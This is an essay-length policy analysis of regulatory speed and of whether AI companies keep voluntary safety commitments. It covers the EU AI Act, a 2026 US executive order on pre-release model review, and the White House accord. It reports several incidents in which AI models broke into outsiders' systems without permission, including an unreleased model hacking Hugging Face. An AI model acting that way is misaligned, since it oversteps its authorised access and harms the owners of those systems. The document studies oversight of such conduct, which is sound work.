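An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, addresses part of his criticism. It covers 361 economically significant rules issued between 2005 and 2014, and measures the time from when the agency first listed each rule on the government's public agenda. The median rule took 401 days. Agencies finished 46% of the rules in under a year, but 40 rules, about one in nine, took more than five years, and six of those took more than ten.

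| Rules studied | When the clock starts | Time to the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14,495 from all federal agencies, 1980s to 2006 | Published proposal | Most well within two years |
| 2,718 from the Interior Department, 1950 to 1990 | Published proposal | Most within one year |
| 90 from the EPA on toxic air pollution | Start of the agency's work | 5.5 years on average |
| 361 economically significant rules, 2005 to 2014 | First entry on the public agenda | Median of 401 days |

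The Cato figures probably still understate how long rulemaking takes. An agency can work on a rule for years before listing it on the agenda, and 22 of the rules came out before they had been listed. Excluding those 22 raises the median to 440 days. Cato's analysts were also arguing that agencies face too few barriers to regulating. Even so, their sample is the most useful of these for AI, because a rule on frontier models would almost certainly be economically significant.

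These findings are compatible, because most rules are small and quick, and about half of the large ones take 13 months or less once they are on the agenda. A minority take a decade, and some agencies have far more of these than others. In the Cato sample, the median rule took just over a year at the agency that runs Medicare and two and a half years at the EPA's air office. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued only four rules in the period, and they took ten years on average. It expects employers to fight nearly everything it does, so it moves very carefully.

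All these agencies follow roughly the same procedure, so the procedure alone can't explain the difference. Political priority explains some of it. President Obama signed large laws on banking and health care in 2010, and by the end of 2012 his administration had finished 61 major rules under them.

State agencies may be even quicker. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states, whose answers suggest that state agencies issue many rules and issue them quickly. The leaders had some reason to make their own agencies sound efficient, but the result fits the federal pattern.

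These studies leave out rules that agencies never started because they expected ten years of lawsuits. Missed deadlines hint at how much work agencies leave undone. Pierce cites a 1985 study that found the EPA had met only 17% of the 328 deadlines Congress set for it in the Clean Air Act.

A deadline of 180 days for rules on frontier AI therefore looks too short. The draft SAFE AI Act allows 18 months, which is longer than the median in the Cato sample, so an agency could probably meet that deadline if the president wanted the rules. If he didn't, or if developers fought them as hard as employers fight safety rules, the rules could take many years.

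### Whether faster rules survive in court

Agencies can speed up by organising their work differently. Carrigan and Mills (2019) studied economically significant rules proposed between 2007 and 2010 in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*. In some agencies, one office drafts the rule and then sends it to lawyers and economists for approval. Others put all these people on a team from the start. Agencies took over 30% fewer days to finish a rule for each additional type of specialist closely involved.

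Judges were more than seven percentage points more likely to set aside some part of a rule when the agency had finished it one standard deviation faster. Agencies that hurried may have made mistakes that opponents could challenge. It's also possible that agencies hurry the rules their opponents most want overturned, and that those rules would have lost anyway.

Even if haste makes rules more likely to fail in court, acting faster may be worth it. Suppose a careful rule takes three years and has a 10% chance of failing in court, while a quick one takes two years and has a 17% chance. If the agency has to start again after each defeat, with the same timing and odds, it would need an average of about 3.3 years of rulemaking to produce a careful rule that survives and 2.4 years to produce a quick one.

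| | Time per attempt | Chance of surviving | Expected time to a valid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rule | 3 years | 90% | 3.3 years |
| Quick rule | 2 years | 83% | 2.4 years |

The quick rule is still almost a year ahead, not counting time in court. The calculation would change if companies had already spent heavily to comply with the failed rule, or if the defeat discouraged the agency from ever trying again.

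### Steamboats, cars and banks

Pierce would like researchers to compare modern agencies with those from before 1906, when courts rarely reviewed what agencies did. His example is steamboats, whose boilers often exploded and killed many passengers. In 1852 Congress created a Board of Supervising Inspectors, which could write rules for boilers and license the people who ran them. The inspectors had to give reasons for their actions, but Congress imposed no other procedure and courts could not review their decisions. Within five years, the board had taken the steps that cut explosions by 80%.

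He contrasts this with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which has a similar job for cars but answers to the courts. According to a 1990 history he cites, the agency took almost 20 years to issue a rule on a single well-known hazard.

The steamboat inspectors acted quickly, but the government as a whole did not. Steamboats had been carrying paying passengers in the United States since 1807, and an earlier safety law of 1838 had done little good. Most of the delay after the danger became obvious happened in Congress, before the board existed, so abolishing court review would not have shortened it. Pierce also compares two agencies more than a century apart, and carmakers in the 1970s were much better organised than steamboat owners in the 1850s.

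Governments have also moved fast by reusing powers they already had. During the financial crisis of 2008, the heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve believed that banks would collapse before any normal procedure was finished. Their lawyers found old statutes that gave them useful powers with no required procedure and no court review. Congress also approved a $700 billion rescue within three weeks of the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Pierce thinks the old statutes were critical in preventing another depression. They worked because earlier legislators had happened to grant suitable powers, and a government can't count on that with a new technology.

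### Europe's AI Act

The European Union started legislating on AI earlier than almost any other government. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it became law in the summer of 2024, a little over three years after the proposal. Its duties then took effect in stages, and the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing it on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Chatbots must now tell users that they are talking to AI, and deepfakes must be labeled.

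The most demanding duties apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties were due to begin on the same day, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards were late. According to the National Law Review, they now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal.

Some of the time spent negotiating the AI Act was useful, because legislators added duties for the developers of general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which the 2021 proposal lacked. If the EU had passed the Act within a year, it would have needed to amend it almost immediately to add these duties. The delay since 2024 is harder to defend, because legislators fixed the starting date before anyone knew whether the standards would be ready.

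The EU was much quicker to amend the Act than to pass it. The Commission proposed the amendment on November 19, 2025, and it became law just over eight months later. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* points out that the new timetable appeared nine days before the old deadline, so companies that had waited for certainty would have had very little time to comply if the deal had fallen through.

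The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to worldwide outrage earlier that year over images made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Members of the European Parliament fought to include the ban, and it took effect on December 2, 2026. The EU, whose legislative process has a reputation for slowness, therefore went from a public scandal to a binding ban in less than a year.

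The EU already had an AI Act to amend and a bill in progress, which helped. The harm was also easy to understand, and few companies wanted to defend it in public. By contrast, duties for high-risk AI affect thousands of businesses that do nothing scandalous, and officials have to work out what "accurate enough" means for each kind of system.

### Congress, the states, Britain and China

Other governments show a similar split between narrow measures and general ones.

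| Government | Measure | Proposed | Approved | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | About 38 months |
| EU | Amendment with the delay and the ban | November 2025 | July 2026 | About 8 months |
| China | Rules on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | About 3 months |
| California | SB 53, on frontier models | January 2025 | September 2025 | About 9 months |
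| New York | RAISE Act, on frontier models | March 2025 | December 2025 | About 9 months |

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, but it has acted on a narrower problem. The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Senators introduced it in June 2024, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. As in Europe, the victims were easy to sympathise with and hardly anyone argued against the law.

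California took nine months to pass SB 53, its law on frontier models, but about 20 months if we count from the introduction of SB 1047, the safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 was also milder than SB 1047. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul spent six months negotiating changes before she signed it.

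These two laws are the best evidence that a legislature can regulate frontier AI before a disaster. Both went from introduction to signature in well under a year, although they impose fairly light duties. New York has since gone further on a risk parents already worry about. A law Hochul signed in October 2026 forbids chatbot operators from offering twelve kinds of unsafe features to children, or to anyone whose age they haven't checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

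Britain quickly hired staff to work on advanced AI but has been slow to legislate. In April 2023 its government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, and by November the taskforce had become the world's first state institute for testing frontier models. In July 2024 ministers promised legislation on the most powerful models, but Britain's approach has remained non-statutory. Winter and Bullock recommend roughly this order, with staff before law, though they want some legal powers as well.

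China was the fastest to make binding rules. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, allowed a month for comments, and had the final version in force by August 2023. The comments seem to have mattered, because the final rules were softer than the draft. But the regulator had no opposition party to persuade and little reason to fear that a court would strike the rules down. Much of its aim was to control political speech, and it already had the staff and powers to do that online. China has still not passed the general AI law that its government put on the legislative plan in 2023.

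Governments tend to be slow to impose costly duties on many companies to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet, though they are not always slow. Supporters of binding rules are asking for duties of this kind. In one European survey, 81% of experts expected AI to outpace governments. This is a forecast rather than a measurement of past delays, and it could prove correct even if governments acted as fast as California did, since a frontier developer can release several models in nine months.

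### A review system in 59 days

The American executive branch has recently moved faster than any of the legislatures, and it changed direction along the way. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order on AI meant to help America win the race by "preempting or penalizing burdensome state regulation", according to the law firm DWT (2025). Morrison Foerster, another law firm, notes that the order was delayed after a draft leaked and many members of Congress, including Republicans, objected. Because a president can't cancel state laws by himself, he directed his advisers in the order to seek a federal law that would.

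About six months later, the same administration was deciding who could use new models. The change began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House prepared an order in response, invited the heads of the leading AI companies to the signing, and then abruptly postponed it in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

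Trump signed a nearly identical text, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full wording. The order set out three steps and allowed officials 60 days to organise them:

1. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
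3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can fix their own systems.

The order calls the arrangement voluntary and states that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model, but events over the summer made that harder to believe.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
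|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the order |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public loses access |
| June 25 | Date of the earliest known message telling an AI company which trusted partners the government has cleared |
| June 26 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group, at the government's request |
| July 8 | The news site Axios reports that the government has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
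| July 31 | Date on the government's seven-page framework for reviewing models |
| August 4 | The White House discusses the framework with technology companies |

The framework was ready 59 days after the order, about a seventh of the time the median rule took in the Cato sample. Officials had started clearing partners even earlier, about five weeks before the date on the document meant to explain the system.

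### What the speed cost

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one does. Conner's argument is mainly about incentives. After the Commerce Department removed one company's models from public use, every other developer knew what the government could do, so OpenAI was hardly free to refuse a request two weeks later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" when he announced it.

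The episode shows that a government request changed how a company released a model. It is weaker evidence of a threat, because OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, including its contract with the Department of Defense. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Only twelve days passed between the limited release of GPT-5.6 and its reported approval, and that delay was justified if the tests found anything important.

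The legal basis a president needs for reviewing AI before its release depends on whether companies are free to refuse. He can ask for a voluntary review without a statute. But as Just Security, a legal publication, explains, he could not lawfully require developers to get permission before a release unless an existing statute gave him that power or Congress passed a new one. If refusing a voluntary review leads to export controls, the review has become compulsory without a vote in Congress.

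The export controls did rest on a statute, but one written for another purpose. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the decision as arbitrary. The decision apparently followed a report from Amazon that someone could bypass the model's safeguards, and officials had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for judging how dangerous a model was. Because they acted after the model's release, they disrupted customers who were already using it. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve also relied on old powers in 2008, but Congress voted on that rescue within weeks, whereas in 2026 it has not voted on the review of AI models.

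Critics on the right share some of these worries. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that any "regulatory choke point" will become a political tool for whoever holds power next. It prefers a suggestion from Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have let government testers try their models before release since 2024, so this could have started immediately and without new powers, but it would not bind a developer that declined to share its model.

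The White House's secrecy about the framework is easier to criticise than its speed. When the framework was finished, an official confirmed that it existed but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Over two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, sued for it on September 1. The first 132 pages the group received were almost entirely blacked out, as pictures in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show.

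On October 30 the government refused to release any of the other 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official list, which includes the framework itself and 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners. Protect Democracy had also asked for records of the legal authority behind the system. The government pointed to a draft of the executive order from late May, which it is also withholding.

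The government's main justification is that publication could cause "grave damage to national security". That is plausible for the classified hacking test, since a developer could train its model to pass a test it had seen, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses officials worry about. Publishing the names of trusted partners might also reveal a company's customers. The justification is much less plausible for an explanation of which law allows the reviews or what a developer must do to have its model cleared.

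Outsiders have had to learn about the framework from leaks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download. The exemption may be reasonable, since the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones. But nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, so open models are the ones it matters most to check beforehand. Under ordinary rulemaking, somebody would have raised this objection during the comment period and the agency would have had to answer it.

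Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats. Nothing suggests this has happened, but voters could not find out if it did, and a developer whose model was held back could not compare its treatment with a rival's.

The administration saved very little time by keeping the seven-page framework secret, because it could have published it in a day. It could have issued a proper rule almost as fast by using the exception that lets agencies skip public comment. The steamboat inspectors of 1852 acted quickly and still gave reasons for their decisions, under a statute that defined their purpose. Congress can't pass such a statute in 59 days. Until it passes one, a developer that disagrees with the government about a model has to guess what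 would happen if it refused.

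## Whether companies keep voluntary safety promises

No federal law requires frontier developers to check that their models don't break into other people's computers, but in September 2026 six companies promised to do so. Letting entrepreneurs lead only works if they keep such promises even when doing so costs them money. AI companies have made enough of these promises for outsiders to examine their record.

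### The White House accord

The promise followed a summer of security incidents at AI companies. OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported four cases of its Claude models entering outsiders' systems without permission, and Meta also had an incident, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

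On September 29, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They should also ensure that models don't hack into systems.
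2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the fixes happen.

The accord sets no penalty for ignoring any of this. Trump called it "morally binding", but safety advocates quoted in The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) said that is different from being enforceable. House Speaker Mike Johnson had mentioned "consequences" for companies that fall short, according to Gold and Talcott's *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (2026), but nobody announced any.

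The signatories disagree with some of the president's advisers about what comes next. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished.

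The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
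| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

### What would count as compliance

A company could meet every deadline in the table without making its models any safer. It could move existing staff into a new "team" and write minimum standards that its models already meet. It has to hire an auditor by December 31, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is weaker still, since the company only "aims" to hold a meeting and can keep the commitment without holding one.

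Another hacking incident wouldn't settle whether companies keep their promises either. If a model broke into a hospital's network, the developer could say that it had controls and was fixing the ones that failed, which is roughly what the accord asks for.

Outsiders will struggle to tell a serious effort from a token one. Only one of the five commitments, the plan for technical controls, has to be public. The company pays its auditor, an arrangement that worked badly for credit ratings, and the auditor reports to the company's board. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, adopted a charter in October. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so the task force can't use it to make an unwilling company provide evidence.

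Existing law gives the promises a little force. If a company announced that it had hired an auditor when it hadn't, the Federal Trade Commission could treat this as deceiving customers. The commission would find it much harder to prove that a company lacked "robust" controls, because the company decides what "robust" means.

Publishing audit details would help more than stronger wording. Each company could name its auditor, say what the auditor was allowed to examine, and list the problems that remain unfixed. It could leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

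### How companies treated the 2023 commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the model weights from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. They said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

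Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each company, two researchers separately looked for the answers in what it had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Five of the six companies in the new accord were in the study, and they averaged 71%. The sixth, xAI, hadn't signed in 2023.

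The answers to individual questions are more revealing than the totals:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report uses the model isn't suitable for | 15 of 16 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for every kind of danger on the list | 2 of 16 |
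| Give safety teams real resources or authority | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 |

Every company described its model's abilities, which it would have done anyway to sell the product. Far fewer showed that they had taken steps that cost money or gave someone the power to delay a release. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

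These scores don't prove that companies broke half their promises, because only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. The scores could also be too high, because half of the companies made no audio or image models but still received all four points for labelling AI-made audio and images. Without those four questions, the data company Palantir would fall from 37% to 27%.

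A bigger weakness is that the study can't show that signing changed any company's behaviour, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The early signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for those who joined two months later, but Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The wording made the promises hard to judge, even for researchers who had all the documents. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, partly because it was unclear what "protecting children" or "advancing privacy" required. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show success, and suggest that companies report on progress after six months. The 2026 accord has deadlines, which the 2023 commitments lacked, but it is almost as vague about what evidence would show success.

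OpenAI was among the companies that scored no point for empowering their safety teams. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety concerns from their own staff months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. This suggests that it was worth asking whether companies empower their safety teams, though it doesn't show what happened in 2023 or 2024.

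### Promises to stop

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more demanding commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. In its framework, each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

Many companies published frameworks, though some were late. Musk's xAI produced a draft in time for the summit but missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version, which it published in August. Google released the Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a safety report and published one a few weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

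Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve of the published frameworks on 65 criteria from established risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They were low partly because the standard was high, since few young industries would do well against the methods used in aviation or nuclear power. But the researchers also found that a company could reach 52% just by copying the best practices already in its rivals' frameworks, which makes the low scores harder to excuse.

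Companies can also rewrite a framework when it becomes inconvenient. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would announce any such change. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause alone, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

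Anthropic's argument may well be right, but it rests on the same prisoner's dilemma that leads others to ask for binding rules, which is a reason not to rely on voluntary promises. A promise to stop is most valuable when rivals are racing ahead, which is also when a company has the most reason to withdraw it. OpenAI's clause could encourage restraint if rivals wanted to avoid setting off a general loosening of safeguards, but it could also let one careless company lower everyone's standards.

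The Hugging Face incident may have tested a voluntary safety promise. OpenAI has promised to stop development at "critical", the top risk level in its framework, and to resume only once it has stronger controls. Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the incident may have crossed that threshold. OpenAI hasn't confirmed whether it did. The company said that the model was a research prototype never intended for release, and that it had deactivated and encrypted the model.

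Shutting the model down was sensible, and it shows that a company can act quickly without a court order. But pausing development would have been much more expensive. OpenAI alone decides whether its own threshold has been crossed, and outsiders don't have the evidence to check whether it kept its pledge.

### What chemical companies did

AI companies' promises are only a few years old, but other industries have tried self-regulation for decades. In December 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. America's main chemical trade association responded in the late 1980s by requiring all its members to join a programme called Responsible Care, whose codes covered pollution, plant safety and other risks.

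King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American law already required factories to report their toxic emissions, so the researchers could compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. After allowing for differences such as size and type of production, they found that members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members.

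They blamed the lack of sanctions. In the programme's early years, members assessed themselves, and the association didn't expel companies that ignored the codes. A heavy polluter could therefore join, benefit from the programme's good name and change very little. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members.

The comparison can't rule out every other explanation. Members may have had older plants that were harder to clean up, or the programme may have pushed companies outside it to improve too. Still, two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that the programme did little to reduce pollution. Plants in the programme released about 16% more toxic pollution than similar plants outside it, but had around 70% fewer accidents.

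Responsible Care seems to have worked better where the members' interests already favoured safety. A company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes, whereas its pollution mostly harms people living downwind. If AI companies behave similarly, they will keep promises to protect their own weights and products more reliably than promises to protect other people. But the 2023 scores for protecting weights were so low that even self-interest may not be enough to make companies keep their promises.

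### What nuclear operators did

America's nuclear operators did better. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set safety standards and inspect one another's plants.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains why nuclear plant operators took the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) seriously. Another meltdown anywhere in the country might have led the public to demand the closure of every reactor, so each company's business depended on the least careful operator. INPO inspected and graded each plant about every two years, using teams that included engineers from other operators. The industry's chief executives heard the grades at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to face the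 others. The operators' shared insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums.

During the 1980s, unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from an average of about seven per reactor per year to about one. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident.

The regulator also mattered to INPO's own authority. For years, INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked only after the shutdown, when INPO told the owner's board how badly its executives had handled the plant and the company's two top executives soon left.

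Inspection has limits too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the commission had been inspecting the plant for years.

### Which conditions AI companies meet

| | Responsible Care, early years | Nuclear operators | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one company's accident hurts the rest | Somewhat | Severely | Somewhat, but rivals may also win its customers |
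| Who inspects | Each company assesses itself | INPO, with engineers from other operators | An auditor the company hires |
| Who sees the results | Mainly the company | All the chief executives | The company's board |
| What happens to a company that does badly | Very little | Embarrassment, higher premiums | Nothing stated |
| Government's role | Regulated pollution, but did not enforce the codes | Could close a plant | Has no general safety law to enforce |

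AI companies share a reputation to some extent. The incidents of summer 2026 led to demands for rules on all frontier developers, including those whose models hadn't hacked anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, might be a starting point for something like INPO, although it doesn't grade its members' safety as INPO does. Its six members had the six highest scores on the 2023 commitments, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies, but they may be the companies that could best afford to keep their promises.

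Competition is a serious obstacle to AI companies inspecting one another. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so they could show each other's engineers everything without losing customers. OpenAI would take a much greater risk by letting Google's engineers examine an unreleased model. Independent inspectors could instead work for all the companies and give each chief executive a grade for every rival without revealing how the rival's models work.

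The government reviews some AI models before release, and its export controls on Anthropic's models showed that it can act against a company. But these powers have little to do with the accord. A nuclear operator that failed an INPO inspection had reason to fear that the commission would find the same faults, whereas if an AI company has a bad audit, no regulator is responsible for checking what went wrong.

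### From a promise to a law

Companies correctly reply that they can promise something long before a legislature can require it. They signed the accord a couple of months after the Hugging Face incident and are due to provide the White House with an auditor about three months after signing. Most of the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it, and Congress may never pass it. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and keep similar policies in different countries.

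Promises can also supply the content of later laws. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and in Seoul other developers agreed to write their own. California's SB 53 then required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Legislators didn't have to invent the idea, and companies had already had time to learn what a framework should contain.

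The same could happen to the accord. Its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and The News International notes that the accord's demands for internal controls and outside auditors already appear in state and federal proposals. OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

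SB 53 makes a company's safety promises enforceable but leaves most of the wording to the company. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. The law may discourage precise promises, because the state could sue a company for breaking a pledge to pause at a specific level of risk but would have little basis for suing over a pledge to "consider appropriate measures." To avoid rewarding vagueness, a law would have to set a minimum for what every framework must promise, including who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

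## Whether innovators can shape the law, and for whose benefit

California's SB 53 requires AI companies to follow safety frameworks, an idea the companies came up with themselves. Companies can also persuade legislators to change laws that stand in their way, as ride-hailing companies did in almost every American state. Statutes have dates and published texts, so this success is fairly easy to show. Showing whether the public gained is harder, because the same law can save passengers money and leave drivers worse off.

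### Businesses that depend on a change in the law

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes companies that enter a business knowing that the law is unclear or unfavorable, and make changing it a material part of their plan. Most companies instead lobby to protect a business they already run. American carmakers, for example, have long fought stricter fuel-efficiency rules, but their founders didn't need to change the law to start selling cars.

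Tesla is one of their examples. Many states forbid carmakers to sell directly to customers, which protects independent dealers. Tesla's founders thought dealers would have little reason to promote electric cars, so their plan depended on changing those laws. Tesla has won exceptions in several states, although much larger carmakers had tried for decades to weaken the same laws. Established companies can use the strategy too. Google already had a legal, profitable search engine when it began developing self-driving cars, but it needed states to allow the cars on their roads.

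The strategy usually has four steps:

1. The company launches in a legal grey area. It argues that whoever wrote the taxi rules could not have had a phone app in mind, and it carries on until officials force it to stop.
2. It grows as fast as it can, even at a loss. Uber once lowered its prices by a quarter in two Californian cities without reducing what drivers earned, so it was paying part of each passenger's fare.
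3. It asks its users to put pressure on officials.
4. It bargains for a new statute. A reliable promise not to enforce the old one would suit it just as well.

The third step works only for companies that people like, and it is much easier for a company that can message every customer.

### How Uber won

In 2014 Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating. Uber sent its Virginia users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him within days. It also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone, and Uber received a temporary permit several weeks later.

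New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, had a similar experience in 2015 when he proposed limiting Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and then directed them to a petition. City hall received over 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

Uber then needed laws that would last. In December 2014, Uber and its rival Lyft drafted a model law with the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group through which companies and mostly conservative state legislators write bills for states to copy. Colorado had passed the first state ride-hailing law earlier that year. By June 2017, 48 states and the District of Columbia had one, according to Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*. By comparison, only a few states have passed safety laws for frontier AI.

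*Informational lobbying, information asymmetry, and the adoption of the ride-hailing model policy* (Wen, 2024) used software to compare the companies' draft with the 86 ride-hailing laws that 49 states passed. The average similarity was 0.68, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is a perfect match. Legislators clearly used a lot of the draft, though the score doesn't mean they copied 68% of it, because any two ride-hailing laws would share some language.

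Wen also examined when lobbying worked best. The table shows how much closer a state's law came to the companies' draft when they hired many more lobbyists than average.

| Circumstance | Extra similarity when it was absent or average | Extra similarity when it was present or high |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearings on ride-hailing | 294% | 9% |
| Local press coverage of the rules | 172% | 38% |
| Legislators' pay, staff and time | 152% | 29% |
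| Lobbyists for taxi companies | 227% | 195% |

The percentages must be measured from low predicted scores, since a score of 0.68 can't almost quadruple when the maximum is 1. The comparisons between circumstances are more useful. Companies had much less influence where legislators heard from other people or could do their own research. New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year, so they can hardly study every industry that approaches them, whereas California's work full-time and have about nine staff each. Opposing lobbyists made surprisingly little difference.

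Hearings may not explain the whole effect, because legislators probably hold them more often on bills that are already controversial, which companies would find harder to control anyway. But a hearing is cheap, so it is worth holding even if it achieves only part of what these figures suggest.

### Who gained from the new laws

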